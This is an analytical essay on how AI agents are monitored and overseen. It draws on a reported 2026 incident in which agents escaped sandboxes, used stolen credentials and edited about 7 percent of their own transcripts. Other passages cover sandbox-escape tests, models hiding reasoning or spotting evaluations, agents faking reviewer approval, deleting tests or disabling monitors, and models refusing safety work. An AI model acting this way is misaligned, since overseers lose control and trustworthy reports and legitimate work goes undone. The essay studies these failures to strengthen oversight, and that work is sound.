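*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Some of these signs were therefore noticed but not acted on. Anyone who treated the July outage as a software fault would have had good reason to close the case once the software worked again.

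OpenAI's staff noticed unexpected behavior by the agents and investigated it, but they did not at first know where it had led. The delay lasted a week, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026). Willison explains that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing and Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, but it took this routine request to connect the two. The information was scattered across two organizations, rather than within one as in Vaughan's "structural secrecy".

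OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this and concludes that monitoring did not fail, because nobody had switched it on. If so, the main problem was coverage. A day's warning would have been enough even if staff had needed two and a half hours to stop the agents, as they did with a run in September.

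There are two reasons to be cautious about this claim. First, someone who runs a monitor on a known incident already knows what it should find, and the alert's usefulness would also have depended on how many other alerts the monitor would have sent that week. Second, an earlier alert might have led to another narrow repair, since people had already responded to the July 4 outage without stopping the agents. Still, an alert that quoted an agent's plan to leave its sandbox would have been much harder to mistake for a software fault.

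The agents' own records were also the main evidence afterward. Henry reports that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, relied on about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators concluded that agents had altered small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out alterations they had missed. Unlike a refrigerator, which can't edit its temperature log even if the log is wrong, the agents could edit the records used to investigate them. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, which was unavailable even to OpenAI's researchers.

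### Shared responsibility in teams of agents

Developers can put agents in teams so that they can catch each other's mistakes. The benefit shrinks if each agent does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. It is one of the ways Sagan thought redundancy could backfire.

Having each agent check less often can cancel the benefit of adding more checkers. If checking for a certain fault always reveals it, an agent working alone that checks 90 percent of the time will catch the fault 90 percent of the time. A team of five agents that each check only 30 percent of the time, independently of one another, will catch it 83 percent of the time. If the agents tend to skip the same checks, the team will catch it even less often.

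Agents can share what they know in a group chat without any of them being responsible for acting on it. If five agents read about a fault, each can leave it to the others, much as a nurse may assume that a colleague is answering an alarm.

Having agents critique each other's work has a similar weakness, since an agent can comment without being responsible for whether the result is safe. If the developer names one agent as safety lead, that agent is responsible for safety even if no other agent raises a concern.

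A safety lead may also lead the other agents to check even less because somebody else is in charge of safety, and the team would then depend heavily on what the lead can recognize. Reasoning from how people behave can't show how strongly any of this affects AI agents, so a developer that uses several of them as monitors needs to test the whole team instead of adding up their individual results.

### Models that are harder to monitor

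A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure for the best model AISI had previously tested was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what they write in their reasoning when researchers instruct them to, though they still find this hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

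OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities and reached a similar conclusion. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training tend to reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It calls both measures imperfect, and a model that can solve a problem without written steps may still write its reasoning down.

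AISI also tested a monitor that saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning. Researchers told models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, to try to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the least protected one, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2, a pre-release version tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of its runs ended in an undetected escape. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32 percent of its attempts, so the problem does not get worse with every model. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

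The test measured what the model could do when told to escape, but not how often it would try without being told. A company needs to know both, because a weak monitor matters less if the model seldom misbehaves.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these results, AISI says that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than it anticipated. In a personal comment, Taylor called existing oversight "pretty decent" because people can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad, but warned that this may not last.

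Developers could rely less on text by examining what a model computes internally. Henry notes that, as far as the published reports show, nobody did this during the July breach. Henry also quotes a Google DeepMind team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggled with large models and long tasks. OpenAI's activation probes, which examine a model's internal computations, don't rely on what the model writes. Their errors may therefore be less correlated with those of a monitor that reads text, but that would have to be measured.

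### What a clean test result means

Testers also look for dangerous behavior by putting models in staged situations. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to work on safety-related tasks. Refusing isn't sabotage, but it leaves unknown what the models would have done if they had accepted.

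A clean result is also less informative if the model suspects it is being tested. The model might deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous skills, or appear more cooperative than it is (O'Brien, *Evaluation Awareness*). Apollo Research (2026) expects this to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognized a test.

In an AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

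Suppose a model gets through 1,000 tests without misbehaving. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, its true rate of misbehavior in such situations is at most about 0.3 percent. But if the model wrote in 960 of them that it suspected a test, only the other 40 can show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 clean results are compatible with a rate as high as 7 percent. The model may also have been suspicious in some of those 40 without writing it down.

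This calculation is too harsh in treating the 960 as worthless, because a model can mention the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. The 96 percent should also be compared with the rate during real work. If the model raised the possibility of a test just as often during real tasks, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart, and it could not limit its good behavior to tests. However, O'Brien writes that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability.

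Testers can make it harder for models to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. Souly and colleagues checked that none of their four models could reliably distinguish the test records from records of real use, so their clean result is stronger than most. They still list awareness of testing and the limited range of scenarios as limitations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with simulated deployment, adversarial audits and monitoring of models during training and internal use. Monitoring real work doesn't require a realistic test, but it relies on the same monitors that AISI found to be weakening.

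### Few rates, mostly from the companies

Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that run them. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misbehavior by its models and published six reports covering the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Publishing them was useful, and a company that wanted only to look safe would have kept them private. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and, as with the reports of alarm-related deaths, the number of reports doesn't show how often the problem occurs. An increase to twelve reports next year could be due to worse models, better monitors or more runs.

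*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained severe attempts to evade oversight, such as falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved the work. About 2 percent contained severe misrepresentations of success. In one of these, the agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it could not convert. At these rates, a firm that runs 1,000 sessions a day would have about 20 severe cases of each kind daily. The sessions came from a public collection and from the research group's own work, so they may not resemble what agents do inside AI companies.

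Even when the denominator is known, a rate depends on the monitor used to measure it. AISI revised a monitor for detecting cheating in its tests several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI describes the resulting counts as lower bounds. This check resembles the comparison of wall monitors with smoke in New York, but the people who found the cases by hand may have missed the same subtle ones as the monitor.

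Monitoring systems also change faster than anyone can audit them. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models, built a new way to stop them and cut its most advanced training off from the live internet. Findings from July are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI monitors its agents now, and the company's own description of the new system cannot replace a second outside test. The models change too. Zhang's study appeared in August, three months before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, so its 2 percent figure describes older agents.

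## What hospital evidence implies for AI oversight

Measurements of AI monitoring are scarce and soon out of date, so several researchers have used evidence from older industries to judge how far people can rely on AI monitoring. Most conclude that AI oversight is weaker than it looks. One uses the same evidence to argue that AI should do more of the checking.

### Drift inside AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies now show all the mechanisms that preceded the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like a delay. Each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write, implement and enforce most of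 the safety rules that apply to them, much as Boeing did a large share of its own certification.

In this account, a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift, because the results it accepts change. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to advance a model to the next stage only with positive evidence that it is safe. The people with the power to stop a model should not report to the managers who want to release it.

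The paper concedes that "consistency is not proof". The public resignations of safety researchers fit the theory, but they also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also know much more about this kind of failure than NASA did in 1986. OpenAI's record in 2026 supports both readings. In July its staff repaired a service that agents had overloaded and let the agents continue, which looks like normalization. In September it paused its most capable models after an agent got online, which a company that no longer saw the danger would be unlikely to do.

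Hospital studies support the narrower claim that people often stop following a safety rule when it takes effort and nobody checks. That is enough reason to test whether staff at AI companies still follow their companies' rules, even if Vaughan's theory turns out not to explain why people stop.

### Reviewers who approve without reviewing

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a person formally supervises the AI but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to make an independent judgment. Reviewers may approve almost everything because the model is excellent or because they have stopped reading, and the approval rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing their agents' actions because of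 time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

Kasneci and Kasneci's paper is a perspective and does not estimate how common the problem is, but an experiment shows how it can happen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. Another group, who first wrote rules about which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about, let through about 60 percent. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so an auditor who looked only at the log would see a human approval beside most of them. Nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and people may take more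 care with their own money and files.

Code review may be becoming less thorough in a similar way. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed proposed code changes in open-source AI projects. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80 percent, but reviewers' comments per line fell by more than half. A manager who tracked only whether reviews took place would have seen no decline. The drop in comments suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, but it could also reflect cleaner code or discussion that has moved elsewhere.

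### A safety case that relies on human oversight

Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage inside a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people to do the same. DeepMind's tests indicated that the model was not.

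Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) dispute that step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, because ordinary controls let the changes through. The reviewers add that AI works faster and at greater scale than employees, and that many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without being caught. If AI also writes the code for the monitors, oversight depends partly on the system it is supposed to check.

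The two disasters disprove the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They don't show how often oversight fails, since nobody counts the faulty updates that colleagues stopped. DeepMind had raised several of these objections itself, and the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment. Their review therefore shows that the argument was incomplete, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

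### The case for an imperfect checker

Radpour draws the opposite conclusion from the same human weaknesses. The developers of a laboratory safety benchmark had judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70 percent accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone, when in a real laboratory it would work alongside a researcher who may be tired, distracted or, after months of routine, used to seeing a rule broken. A language model has none of these problems, so it could catch hazards that the researcher overlooks.

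The argument assumes that the person and the AI miss different hazards, and a moderate correlation between their errors would remove much of the benefit. It also assumes that people act on the AI's warnings. In Radpour's average case, if the person acts on only half of the warnings, the pair misses 13 of 100 hazards instead of 6. People may also look less carefully once they have an AI to help them. The benefit disappears if the person's own misses rise from 20 to about 31 when they act on half of the warnings, or to about 67 when they act on all of them.

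Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on people acting on the warnings, and cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. This study is better evidence than the multiplication because the measured error rate for doctors and AI together already includes shared mistakes and ignored warnings. But doctors making a diagnosis expect to weigh a second opinion, so the result may not apply to someone approving hundreds of actions by a software agent.

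Radpour and the critics of human oversight can both be right. Adding an imperfect AI checker usually helps if everyone keeps checking as before. The danger comes when a company drops an older check because it has the new one, or when reviewers quietly do the same.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

Many properties of AI systems have no agreed limit or direct test, unlike the airflow in an isolation room, which has an agreed pressure limit and can be tested with a puff of smoke. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked three AI-simulated reviewers to decide which of 125 actions by coding agents were too risky to run without approval. The most lenient reviewer judged 87 safe, and the most cautious judged 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones, but a monitor can't have a single correct alarm limit if its users disagree this much about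 what is dangerous.

Engineers can still test some properties of an AI system directly. They can try to reach the internet from inside a sandbox, compare a log with known actions, or order a halt and time it. Hospital audits are a good guide for these checks, but they help little in judging whether a model would behave well with more power than anyone has yet given it, because no test shows that directly, as a smoke tube shows which way air flows.

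An AI model may also behave differently if it suspects a test, whereas a room doesn't react to being watched. Hospital staff can react too, which is why the French researchers who tracked a new rule for a year told almost nobody that they were counting. Covertly observing staff is therefore a closer parallel to testing AI than auditing airflow is, although an AI may be much better than a busy doctor at noticing that it is being observed.

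The volumes also differ greatly. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. On its most-used internal platform, monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI has filtered and summarized the flags. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, so people read at most about one record in a million. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people reading 50 a week would need 100 weeks to read them all, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

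Fifty records may be enough if the filter reliably picks the worst ones, but outsiders can't tell whether it does, because Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps. Research on alarm fatigue is of little help here, because a nurse at least has a chance to hear each alarm, whereas most of these flags never reach a person. The main risk is that the filter wrongly discards a serious case. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that this can continue for a long time before a failure reveals it.

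Automated reviewers can handle the volume and do not tire, but they may share blind spots with the models they review. The evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from a different developer would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among those from the same developer. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of automated judge. These studies tested how models answer questions or grade work, so the correlation could be higher or lower when a monitor looks for sabotage. A developer would have to measure it on cases that people had identified by other means.

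Staged tests are easier to run on AI models than in hospitals, where simulating an emergency interrupts real work. A developer can run the same model through thousands of staged situations without endangering a patient and save every step for later study.

### Seven measures, graded by their evidence

The table grades seven measures that AI developers could take. "Strong" means repeated measurements support the measure and the reasoning carries over to AI. "Moderate" means there is good evidence of the problem but less evidence that the measure solves it. "Weak" means the support comes mainly from single cases or argument.

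| Measure | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct checks that bypass the monitor | Strong where a direct test exists, otherwise weak | Two audits that compared room monitors with actual airflow |
| Alarms for a monitor that has stopped | Moderate | Hospital investigations and aircraft safety rules |
| Planted test cases | Moderate | Visual search experiments and unannounced tests in an emergency department |
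| Published coverage | Moderate | Unmonitored rooms and unmonitored AI training runs |
| Alert volumes people can handle | Moderate | Experiments on false alarms, but little proof that fewer alarms improve care |
| A named owner for each alert | Weak | Single investigations |
| Written expiry dates for exceptions | Weak | Accident histories and one study of a fading rule |

Direct checks should include tests of the checks themselves. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which failures were recreated to confirm that the tests would catch them. The researchers also compared the project's checks with 84 security concerns that outsiders had listed independently, and found that the checks covered 69. Without the outside list, the project's operator might not have known about the other 15. This was a single project, but any developer could repeat both steps.

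Developers need an alarm that alerts them when a monitor stops, because agents or staff can switch monitoring off. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to disable its own monitoring. One remedy would be to send the monitor a harmless record every few minutes that should always trigger an alert. If the alert did not arrive, a separate system would notify the staff on duty. This would reveal a stopped monitor or a broken alert channel, but not a monitor that misses subtle cases. Staff also have to know what the notice means, as the death at Massachusetts General showed.

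Planted test cases measure how much automated monitors and human reviewers miss together. US regulators already require clinical laboratories to test samples whose correct results are withheld from them. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a software backdoor, throughout AI agents' work and reporting the share that neither monitors nor people catch. Some outside testers have tried this on automated monitors, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar measure and rates its feasibility as low to moderate because it needs a realistic copy of the company's working environment. The planted flaws should vary, since people in the visual search experiments improved mainly at finding the targets they had practiced on.

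Companies can easily overstate how much of their agents' activity they monitor. Anthropic's figures apply to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in "most" settings. A useful report would give separate figures for the share of activity that software records, the share that a monitor scores and the share that a person reads, and would list what those figures leave out. Publishing them might push companies to close the gaps, but nobody has tested this, and a company could instead choose a denominator that makes its coverage look good.

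Reducing the number of alerts may help less than it seems. Turan's simulation assumes that a reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. When every action was sent to this reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when only the riskiest 64 percent of actions were sent. But this improvement follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which no one has measured in people. In Yan's experiment, the group with fewer prompts let more overreach through, though the two designs also differed in other ways.

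Making alerts clearer may matter as much as reducing their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These reports can't show how often approval worked, but the 31 cases are consistent with the chemical-plant experiments, where students made better decisions when they could check an alarm.

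A named owner is useful only if that person can act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that overseers need both the understanding to recognize a problem and the power to intervene, and that responsibility without power creates an illusion of control. The Cleveland fertility clinic's named contact was seldom on site. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers to protect their attention, so a company would do better to assign alerts to whoever is on duty, with a deputy, than to one permanent person. It should also send the person on duty occasional test alerts.

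Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary exceptions from becoming permanent. A time limit, for example, would have switched back on the operating room alarms that somebody set to "suspend indefinite." Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want safety cases to include a period of validity and the model changes that would end it sooner. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that a model lacks according to its safety case. But an expiry date achieves little if managers renew the exception automatically, much as NASA repeatedly waived its launch constraint. A renewal could require new evidence and a signature from someone outside the project.

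### How many items to audit

Companies can't check everything by hand, but a random sample can show whether a problem is common. Bodkin and colleagues propose using samples to check whether people at AI companies still understand the work they approve. In their comprehension audits, independent experts choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. No company has tried the method yet.

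Suppose that a fraction q of items is faulty and that an audit always recognizes a faulty one. The chance that n random audits find at least one fault is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When 5 percent of items are faulty, it takes 59 audits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fault, because the chance of finding none is about 5.1 percent with 58 audits and about 4.8 percent with 59. For the same fault rate, Bodkin and colleagues give 45 audits for a 90 percent chance and 90 for a 99 percent chance.

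Real audits miss some faults. If each audit detects only 70 percent of faulty items, q in the formula becomes 0.7q and the numbers rise.

| Share of items that are faulty | Audits needed if they recognize every fault | Audits needed if they recognize 70% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

A company that completes 59 audits without finding a fault can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of its items are faulty. If it has 10,000 items, several hundred could still be faulty. By the same calculation, reviewers who catch all 59 of 59 planted flaws probably miss fewer than 5 percent of flaws of that kind.

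The items must also be a random sample from the whole company. Suppose it has 20 equally large teams and one of them understands none of its work, which makes 5 percent of all items faulty. If the auditors take their 59 items from only 10 teams, they have a 50 percent chance of including the failing team, and examining more items from those 10 teams would not raise it. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors pick items that look suspicious. This finds faults faster, but auditors can't use these results to estimate how common faults are, so the company should report them separately from the random audits.

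Random audits work best for common problems, such as teams that no longer understand their code. They are impractical for rare and severe ones, because finding a fault present in 1 of every 10,000 items would take about 30,000 audits. People at Anthropic read roughly 50 records each week, which would almost be enough for the first row of the table if they were chosen at random. But the records come from flagged cases, so staff can't use them to estimate how many faults the monitors miss. Staff could begin to estimate this by also reading a few randomly chosen unflagged records each week. At six a week, they would check about 300 in a year.
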